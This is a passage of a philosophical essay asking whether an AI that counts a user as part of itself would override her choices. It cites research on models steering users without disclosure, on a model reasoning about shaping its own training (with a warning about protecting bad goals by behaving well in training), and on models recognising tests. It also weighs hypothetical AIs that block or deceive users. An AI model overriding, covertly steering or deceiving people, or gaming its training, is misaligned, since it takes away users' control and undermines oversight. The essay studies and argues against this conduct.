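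Berlin conceded that tyrants could twist negative liberty in the same way, and said his case against positive liberty rested on history. So Taylor and Christman seem right that valuing self-control doesn't commit anyone to coercing others. But Christman avoids coercion by applying self-government to one person at a time, and Taylor by refusing to let anyone else decide what a person really wants. Morse's proposal would remove Christman's safeguard, because it relies on the AI having a self larger than one individual. Whether the AI then coerced people would depend heavily on whether it still refused to decide for them what they really wanted.

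### What cells give up

Aquinas and Pius XII both assumed that the parts of a body have no aims of their own. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin thinks they do, though very modest ones. A single cell works to keep its voltage or chemistry within certain limits. When joined to other cells, it takes part in much larger projects, such as regrowing a salamander's leg and stopping when the leg is complete.

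Levin's explanation of how cells join together depends partly on gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. An ordinary chemical signal arrives at a cell's outer surface, so the cell can respond to it as something foreign. But when an injured cell's calcium level jumps, the calcium can pass through a gap junction into the next cell with nothing to mark where it came from. The second cell then reacts as if it had been injured too. Connected cells can't gain by harming each other, because the harm soon comes back to them. Levin describes them as parts of a single larger self.

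In cancer, gap junctions close and cells drop out of this larger self. They behave like their single-celled ancestors again, multiplying and moving as if the rest of the body were just their surroundings. On this view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, but its self has shrunk. This resembles Morse's hope in reverse and gives that hope some support, because it suggests that how an agent treats its neighbours can depend on where its self ends. Experiments in frogs have suppressed tumours by managing the electrical connections between cells, even when the cells carried strong cancer-causing genes.

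The treatment sounds less attractive as a model for people. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation between Adam Omary, Roy Baumeister, and Michael Levin*, Levin describes forcing the cells to reconnect, after which they "forget about their little local goals" and work for the collective again. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (Moreddu and Levin, 2025) describes cancer from the cells' side as a "liberation" from a body that made them serve goals that weren't their own and routinely die for its sake. This is only a figure of speech, and treating a tumour doesn't wrong it. But if an AI thought of Ana as a cell, it might see her wish to leave the larger self as a disease and try to cure it.

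Levin doesn't recommend the body as a model for society. He warns that when people lose their identities in a massive collective, its goals always diverge from theirs, and it can discard them as easily as a person sheds skin cells. He calls for research into binding policies, his term for ways of connecting individuals that let them benefit from acting as a group while keeping their own goals and freedom. He adds that the policies evolution found for cells may not be the ones people want, but he doesn't say which would be better.

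A large self also has a practical reason to leave its parts some independence. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, argue that organisms are robust and adaptable only because their parts remain partly autonomous. An AI might conclude that it would do better if people kept making many of their own decisions. But it would then leave them only as much freedom as suited the whole, and it might still discard them, as a body sheds skin cells even though it benefits from their independence.

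Skin cells differ from people in several ways that affect whether this is acceptable. A cell can't tell its neighbour's calcium from its own, whereas Ana knows that the wish to keep her off the rock face is not hers. The AI would have to take that knowledge away to bind her as tightly as a cell. A skin cell also shares its genes with the cells that produce eggs or sperm, so its lineage can gain from its death. An AI that preserved Ana's memories would offer her something a little like this, though she may care more about next summer. A cell's goals are also tiny, whereas Levin points out that humans can pursue goals they know will outlast their own lives.

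People can also respond to reasons. Levin ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. One has to rewire a clock, but one can reset a thermostat, train an animal and persuade a human being with an argument. But his ranking is a guide to what works, and it places persuasion at the human end because persuading someone is usually easier than rewiring their brain. For a sufficiently powerful AI, changing Ana directly might be easier than convincing her, and the AI would then need some other reason to argue with her.

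One difference between body parts and people is less clear-cut than Pius XII supposed. He said a bodily part has no purpose outside the body, but Levin's laboratory has made small organisms, called xenobots, from frog skin cells, and they move about on their own. If skin cells can live apart from the frog, the ability to live apart can't be enough to give a part a claim against the whole.

### Parts that object to treatment

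Moreddu and Levin also call cancer a "dissociative identity disorder" of the body's cells. People with the actual disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, have two or more distinct personality states, known as alters, and gaps in memory that ordinary forgetting can't explain. An alter may have its own name, age and opinions, speak of the others as different people, and object to treatment that would end its separate existence. Many clinicians trace the disorder to severe childhood abuse, while critics suspect that suggestions from therapists and popular culture produce or shape many of the alters.

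The Boston neurologist Morton Prince described a famous example in *The Dissociation of a Personality* (1906). His patient, whom he called Miss Beauchamp, had a mischievous alter named Sally. Sally claimed to stay conscious while the other personalities were in charge, and she wrote her own autobiography. Prince decided that the real Miss Beauchamp was a combination of two of the others and set about restoring her. Sally protested that she had as much right to live as they did, and obstructed the treatment for a long time before she gave in. Prince plainly liked her, but he did not think her refusal settled whether the treatment should continue.

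Therapists now go about this more gently. The International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation published the third revision of its *Guidelines for Treating Dissociative Identity Disorder in Adults* in 2011. The guidelines treat the patient as one person, who is responsible for what any of the alters does. But they advise therapists to help the alters communicate and cooperate, and not to take sides, shut out disruptive alters or tell the patient to get rid of any. The guidelines regard complete fusion, in which the alters merge and stop feeling separate, as the most stable result. They also recognise that many patients can't achieve fusion or don't want it, and that cooperation may be a more realistic goal.

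As in Internal Family Systems, this courtesy toward the parts is meant to help the whole patient. A therapist listens to an angry alter because dismissing it tends to make the patient worse. The guidelines don't give the alter a right to go on existing. They also leave a hard question open, because if one alter asks for fusion and another refuses, somebody has to decide which one speaks for the patient.

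In *Moral Status and the Treatment of Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2002), the philosopher Tim Bayne argued that the disorder poses a problem for many bioethicists. They hold that certain psychological capacities, such as self-awareness, are enough to give a being full moral status. On a common description of the disorder, alters have these capacities. If so, a therapist who eliminates an unwilling alter may be doing something as serious as killing a person. The law professor Elyn Saks had raised the same possibility in a 1994 article on integration, murder and whether alters are persons. Bayne thought most people would find this conclusion very hard to believe, and that bioethicists should therefore reconsider their view of moral status.

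One could resist the conclusion by denying that alters are as separate as they seem. The psychologist Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues tested patients who reported that one alter could not remember what another had learned, and found that the information still affected their responses. This suggests that alters share more of a mind than they report, but it doesn't show that they share an outlook, since two people can remember the same events and disagree about them.

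Another answer is that fusion doesn't kill an alter, because its memories, skills and concerns live on in the patient. This seems reasonable when all the alters contribute to the result. It is harder to defend in Sally's case, because Prince planned to restore Miss Beauchamp without her.

Even if therapists may sometimes press a reluctant alter to merge, they have a reason that an AI would lack. Alters share one body, so they can't live apart, and if one wants to go to work on Monday and another wants to stay in bed, only one can have her way. Ana and the AI don't share a body. She can go climbing while it does something else, and their disagreement doesn't need to end in a single decision.

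### Persons larger and smaller than a human being

The philosopher Carol Rovane offers the best support for thinking that an AI and a human could really be one person. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she argues that a person is an agent committed to rational unity, which means it tries to bring its beliefs and aims together, work out what would be best all things considered, and act on the answer. A person, on this definition, need not be the size of one human being. Several people who deliberate from a joint point of view to pursue a shared project can form a group person. One human being can also contain several persons if each deliberates separately and pursues its own projects, as some alters in dissociative identity disorder might.

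But an AI couldn't create such a union just by counting someone as part of itself. On Rovane's account, Ana and the AI would form one person only if they both deliberated from a joint point of view. As long as she thinks it through for herself and concludes that she should climb, there are two persons with two opinions. Rovane also thinks that persons can engage with one another in a special way, by trying to influence each other through reasons without interfering with each other's agency. Locking up Ana's climbing shoes would not be engaging with her in this way.

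A gradual merger would be more troubling. Ana might plan more and more of her life with the AI, until she no longer formed a separate view about how to spend her summers. Rovane's theory would then imply that the human being had survived but the person who used to deliberate on her own had not. If the AI decided that she should give marrow to Ben, there would be no separate person within the group to refuse. Yet the needle would still hurt her and not the AI. Anyone who thinks she would still have a complaint must believe that something besides a separate point of view can give a part standing.

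### What gives a part standing

Having experiences seems enough to give a being at least some standing to object. An infant can't argue and has hardly any outlook on life, but hurting it needs a justification, and others can object on its behalf. A smoker's craving is unpleasant too, but the smoker is the one who feels it, so he owes no other sufferer a justification.

Someone with a viewpoint of their own can also object to how their life is going. Keeping an infant comfortable may be most of what one owes it at that moment, but Ana could be comfortable on the ground and still reasonably think that her life was going worse. Schelling's cold boy has a complaint of this kind against the warm boy who took the blanket away, even though they are the same person, because things look very different to him in the middle of the night.

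The capacity to object is a less reliable sign that there is someone who can be hurt. A company can object through its lawyers, and a programmer can make a machine print "please stop", even when there is no one to hurt. But if a being has experiences and a viewpoint and can also object, others owe it more. They can ask for its consent, so they need an excuse for going ahead without it, and they can hear its reasons, so they owe it an answer.

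| Part | Has experiences of its own | Has its own viewpoint | Can object and give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cell | Unknown, but at most very slight | Very small goals | No |
| Craving | No, the smoker feels it | No | No |
| Infant in a family | Yes | Barely | No, but others can object for it |
| Alter | Disputed | Often seems to | Yes |
| Included human | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If an AI moved its self-boundary to include Ana, nothing in the bottom row would change. She would feel the same pain, care about the same rock faces and have the same objections. Premise 3 looks plausible for a craving because the smoker owns the craving and it also has none of these features, so ownership can seem to explain what the lack of these features actually explains. Ana has all of them, and the AI's claim that she belongs to it gives her no less reason to expect an answer, so premise 3 is false as an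 ethical claim.

A defender of the premise could say that this treats inclusion too shallowly. Levin thinks that if two minds were coupled closely enough, a new composite self would replace them. If Ana and an AI merged so completely that they had one stream of experience and one set of aims, there might be nobody left to override. But that possibility would be a reason to ask Ana before the merger, while she could still refuse. It would not justify an AI in overriding her merely because it had come to think of her as part of itself.

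Premise 3 is false, but people can still act on it. The doctors who experimented on prisoners in the concentration camps could see that the prisoners felt pain, had lives they wanted to return to, and could say no. Pius XII added that in 1952 he could still find reports of medical experiments that described every stage with "calm objectivity" and never discussed whether the experiment was permissible.

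## Whether an AI would carry the practice over to people

Premise 4 is a prediction that an AI would treat the humans it counts as part of itself as people treat their own impulses. The prediction could come true even though premise 3 is false as an ethical claim. It could also fail for reasons unrelated to ethics, for instance if the AI had no habits of self-control to carry over.

### Reasons for and against the prediction

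Language models learn from human writing, much of which praises self-mastery. Some of it also takes the step that premise 4 predicts, from controlling oneself to controlling other people. Plato moves from ruling one's appetites to ruling farmers and craftsmen. Berlin describes political leaders who made a similar move, and argues against it. A model trained on both would have been exposed to the inference and the case against it.

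Another reason to expect the prediction to come true is that any agent with several aims needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Suppose an AI wants to finish a financial report by five o'clock and also to check every figure. At half past four it sees that it can't do both, so it drops the remaining checks. This procedure has no step for getting permission. If the AI treated Ana's wish to climb as one more aim in the same procedure, it could drop her wish just as easily, even if it had never read about willpower.

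But dropping an aim is milder than disciplining it. The smoker needs self-control because his craving comes back every night, whereas an aim that an AI has dropped may stop affecting what it does. If the AI dropped Ana's wish, it would stop booking mountain huts for her, but she could still book them herself. Her wish would go on producing behaviour after the AI had decided against it, which the AI's other dropped aims might never have done. The AI would need a method for dealing with a part of itself that persists, and human writing about self-control would offer many.

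That writing also shows the difference between people and desires. Writers say both "my craving" and "my daughter" but treat the two very differently. A man who calls his wife his better half still asks her before he sells her car. A model has probably learned from far more examples of people consulting their relatives than of people overriding them as they would a craving, so counting Ana as part of itself might lead it to treat her as family.

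### How present models regulate themselves

Some experiments bear on whether models have anything like impulses. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered models' activations to steer them toward a pain-like state, then offered them two buttons. In one pair, the first button would relieve the model's pain but permanently delete the user's poems and photos of their children, and the second flipped a switch connected to nothing. Without steering, the two larger models chose a harmful button first between 0% and 4% of the time. Steering led models to choose the harmful button. An internal state can therefore push a model into an act it would otherwise avoid, much as a craving can push a person, whether or not the model feels anything. Here the user is harmed because the model has too little self-control.

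Models can also partly regulate what they represent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. They measured how closely the models' activations matched a pattern they had linked to that word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it more than unrelated words when told not to, like the people who tried not to think of a white bear. In older models the word remained active in the final layer, just before the output, and the researchers compare this to a "motor impulse". In Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, it had faded by that layer.

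The models responded similarly when the prompt promised a reward for thinking about the word. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase made much less difference, so the models were probably responding to the request itself. But the researchers tried only a few kinds of prompt and can't be sure that their patterns capture just the intended word. A model that stops thinking about aquariums on request also has no commitment of its own against aquariums, so it is following an instruction rather than controlling itself.

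The behaviour closest to self-control in these studies appeared in tests that didn't mention training or future models. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that while reviewing standard tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research, they noticed the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoning about how its actions might affect its own training. Sometimes it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations.

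This resembles Ainslie's smoker, who refuses tonight's cigarette because he sees it as a test case for all the later ones. For the smoker, the link between tonight and tomorrow is mostly his own expectation, whereas training could cause a model to repeat what it has just done. If GLM-5.3 extended the habit to people, it might leave Ana alone to avoid becoming an agent that overrides people, or it might stop one climb because it expected that climb to lead to others.

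Højmark and Newman suspect that the reasoning developed from attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well during training so that training didn't change them.

### How present models treat people's choices

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of whether language models help people with eccentric values, though no common test has a model look after a climber. It tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each. In one set, the user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores well if it helps the user follow the odd value and badly if it steers the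 user toward the ordinary benefit. The average score was 42.1%. Meta's models did best, at 56.2%, and Anthropic's worst, at 25.1%.

In another set, the user asks the model to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Models score well by leaving the decision to the user. Anthropic's models scored highest, at 59.5%, against an average of 39.2%. Models typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models were therefore the most likely both to hand a decision back and to talk people out of unusual values.

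A language model did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with the average of 468 human raters, though individual raters agreed with each other even less. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. A fondness for palindromes is also a poor proxy for a way of life, since a model might defer to Ana because climbing matters to her, or resist her because climbing could kill her.

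Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models in *Advising or Convincing?* on 220 questions without a correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model pick a side. In fresh conversations, they had users lean toward one side or the other and scored how far each reply supported the model's own side, from −4 to +4. The average of the scores for the two leanings measures the influence of the model's view, and half their difference measures the influence of the user's.

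For example, suppose a model privately thinks Ana should give up climbing. If its reply scores +3 when she leans toward giving up and +1 when she leans toward carrying on, the model's influence is 2 and hers is 1. A model that simply followed her would score +4 and −4, so its influence would be 0 and hers would be 4.

When users asked for the best argument for one side, every model supplied it with almost no trace of its own view. When users wanted help thinking through a hypothetical question, the models' own views began to show, most of all on moral questions. Users' leanings had the least influence when the users faced the decision themselves and would have to live with the result. That influence fell by a further half a point on average, while the influence of the models' own views stayed about the same.

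In the hypothetical cases, when models privately disagreed with the user's position, 46% of their replies criticised it one-sidedly, compared with 16% when they agreed. Of the critical replies, 85% didn't disclose that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok 4.6 in 1%. On public policy, three of the six models largely adopted the user's position.

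This kind of steering resembles the gentler methods of self-control, because it changes how an option looks without forbidding it. The user can still close the conversation and ask somebody else. Such steering happens even in models that nobody has trained to count users as part of themselves, so evidence for premise 4 would have to show that counting users this way makes the steering more common or more forceful.

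Some people hand over their decisions without being steered into it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, adopt values that weren't really theirs or act against their own values. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. A few later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

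Sharma and colleagues don't assume that deferring to an AI is harmful in itself, and they mostly measured the potential for harm. But in the conversations that users rated, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. Developers often train models partly on such ratings, which could teach an AI that people like to be governed. An AI that counted people as part of itself would then have another reason to expect them to thank it for overriding them.

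None of these studies tests an AI that counts humans as part of itself. They show how current models treat users as separate parties. Under premise 4, that treatment would change if an AI counted users as part of itself.

### What developers tell their models

Developers do try to teach AIs to respect people's choices. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, published in January 2026, that tells it to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Ana's climbing is such an activity.

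OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Within limits OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and treat people's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they value.

These norms count against premise 4, because an AI that followed them would let Ana climb. But both documents assume that the model and the user are separate parties. An AI that regarded Ana's life as part of its own might conclude that a rule about her own life no longer settled the matter. It could also treat her instructions as only one of several signals of what the larger self valued. Anthropic's constitution mostly explains the reasons for its norms, which may help. A model that had learned why people should run their own lives would be less likely to think that those reasons no longer applied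 once its self-boundary changed.

The norms may also change before anybody builds an AI of the kind Morse imagines. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI intends its spec to apply up to three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. It still argues that the behaviour developers aim for now will strongly influence later, more powerful models. If so, a future AI could inherit both today's respect for autonomy and today's habit of steering people without telling them.

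### Keeping a boundary around each person

Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips, which they store in their garages or, if they are richer, in warehouses. Their neighbours may think this a sad waste, but it is the group's own business as long as nobody gets hurt. He calls a preference about what other people do with what is theirs a "meddling preference". Tolerant people may have such preferences, but they don't impose them on others just because they have the power to.

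An AI could count Ana as part of itself and still recognise a boundary around her. If she is part of the AI, then stopping her from climbing seems to be a way of managing its own affairs rather than meddling in hers. But Carlsmith says that parents may not abuse their children even in their own living rooms, so a child still has boundaries that the owner of the house must respect.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who began a series of essays on boundaries in 2022, argues that theories of rational agents need boundaries as a basic concept alongside preferences. In Nash's model of bargaining, Ana starts with nothing if the AI could take everything. Critch suggests it would be better to start with everyone's boundaries intact. Ana would then have control of her own body, time and mind, and the AI would have to offer her something before she gave any of it up.

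This would be one of the binding policies Levin called for. Drawing the boundaries would be difficult. Carlsmith admits that philosophers have never settled what makes something a person's own, and he accepts that people may cross a boundary to stop torture or genocide behind it. An AI might try to stretch that exception to cover a climber who was risking only her own life.

Developers could add a boundary to Hendrycks's sum S by having the AI first rule out every action that interfered with Ana's body, time or beliefs without her agreement. It would then choose the remaining action with the highest S. The AI couldn't stop her from climbing, even though that would raise S by 3. It could still make an honest argument, and one with a 20% chance of persuading her would raise S by an expected 0.2 × 3, or 0.6.

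A misleading argument that worked 90% of the time would be worth 2.7, so the AI would have a strong incentive to trick her into agreeing. The rule would therefore have to define agreement strictly enough to exclude deception, pressure and any tampering with her desires. Someone other than the AI would also have to check that she had really agreed.

A right to refuse and to leave would let Ana protect herself when the AI misjudged what she had agreed to. To use it, she would need somewhere safe to go, and money, transport and sources of information that the AI didn't control. If the AI protected only what it counted as itself, leaving would make her an outsider whom it treated as a means to an end, and few people would dare to leave. People could leave freely only if the AI also respected those outside its self-boundary.

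Developers could also require the AI to prefer actions that people can undo. If it throws out the smoker's cigarettes, he can buy more after breakfast, as long as it lets him use his card. Ana can't get back a summer she spent at home. Changes to her desires are harder still to reverse, because she might not want her love of rock faces restored once the AI had removed it. Developers would therefore have to base the rule on what she would have wanted before the change, or forbid the AI to alter her desires at all.

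### What inclusion would still add

An AI that kept these rules toward strangers would leave Ana alone whether or not it counted her as part of itself. The rules would then be what protects her, and counting her as part of itself would add little except a temptation to break them. Someone who accepts the argument from self-control could reasonably tell developers to build in the rules without changing what the AI counts as part of itself.

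A defender of inclusion can reply that an AI needs a motive to follow rules. Carlsmith suggests that only power and ethics keep a boundary from being crossed. People would have little power over a superintelligence, so its own values would have to keep it within the rules. An AI that cared about Ana might not want to get round the consent rule, while one that saw the rule only as an obstacle would look for something like the misleading argument.

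This reply is convincing only if the AI cares about Ana's will as well as her welfare. If it cared only about her welfare, it would gladly keep the rule when she chose well and would most want to break it when she chose badly, which is when she needs its protection. Caring about her as a separate person could also motivate the AI to keep the rule, as it does for a good friend. Morse hopes that concern for others would last longer than ordinary care if it were part of an AI's drive to preserve itself. Researchers could begin to test whether it would, and whether the habits of self-control would come with it.

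### An experiment

A test of premise 4 would have to vary both whether a model counts a person as part of itself and how strictly it governs itself. Researchers could start with an open-weight model, whose internal workings they can inspect, and train it to have a tendency it could restrain, such as making risky choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could report this tendency when asked. Half the versions of the model would then learn to keep the tendency in check, and half would learn to indulge it when it did little harm. Within each half, some versions would learn to count a particular user as part of themselves, and the rest would learn to care about her just as much, but as a separate person.

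Each version would then run a simulated household for her, with control of her shopping, calendar and bank card. She would ask for things the model had reason to think were bad for her, such as cigarettes or a week of climbing alone. In some scenarios overriding her would benefit her, and in others it would benefit someone like Ben. The researchers would record whether the model did as she asked, argued first, sought her permission, steered her without telling her or blocked her. They would also have her object calmly, to see whether the model relented or treated her objection as a symptom.

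Premise 4 predicts a particular pattern, which these invented figures illustrate.

| How often the model overrides her | Strict with its own inclinations | Lenient with its own inclinations |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about her as someone else | 12% | 10% |
| Counts her as part of itself | 30% | 11% |

Strictness raises overriding by 2 percentage points when she is someone else and by 19 when she is part of the model. The 17-point difference is the sign that the model has carried its self-discipline over to her. If both figures in the bottom row were 30%, it would mean that including her makes the model overbearing for some reason unrelated to self-control, while 30% throughout the left-hand column would mean that a strict model is strict with everyone. With rates of around 15%, about 400 independent scenarios per version would give the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point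 difference.

The researchers would also need to confirm that the training had worked. A model might say the user was part of itself only because it had learned the phrase, and still treat her requests like anyone else's. They could check whether it handled her wishes the way it handled its own inclination, while still knowing which were hers, as models did after self-other overlap training. If it didn't, the experiment would not have created the situation premise 4 describes, and the researchers could conclude little from a low rate of overriding.

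Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI reports that a model can correctly recognise a test of its alignment and still guess wrongly which behaviour the test rewards, for example that it should follow every instruction. Such a model would look respectful in the simulated household for the wrong reason. The researchers could make the tasks look ordinary, read the model's reasoning and examine its activations. Pradhan and colleagues studied a model that followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, and they could still detect the side it privately favoured with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. A similar method might reveal whether a compliant version had judged that it ought to suppress the user's wish.

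If inclusion did increase overriding, the researchers could add the consent rule and repeat the experiment, giving each version a chance to use a misleading argument to get the user's agreement. If the versions that counted her as part of themselves took that chance less often than the versions that cared about her as someone else, inclusion would have given them a motive for keeping the rule.
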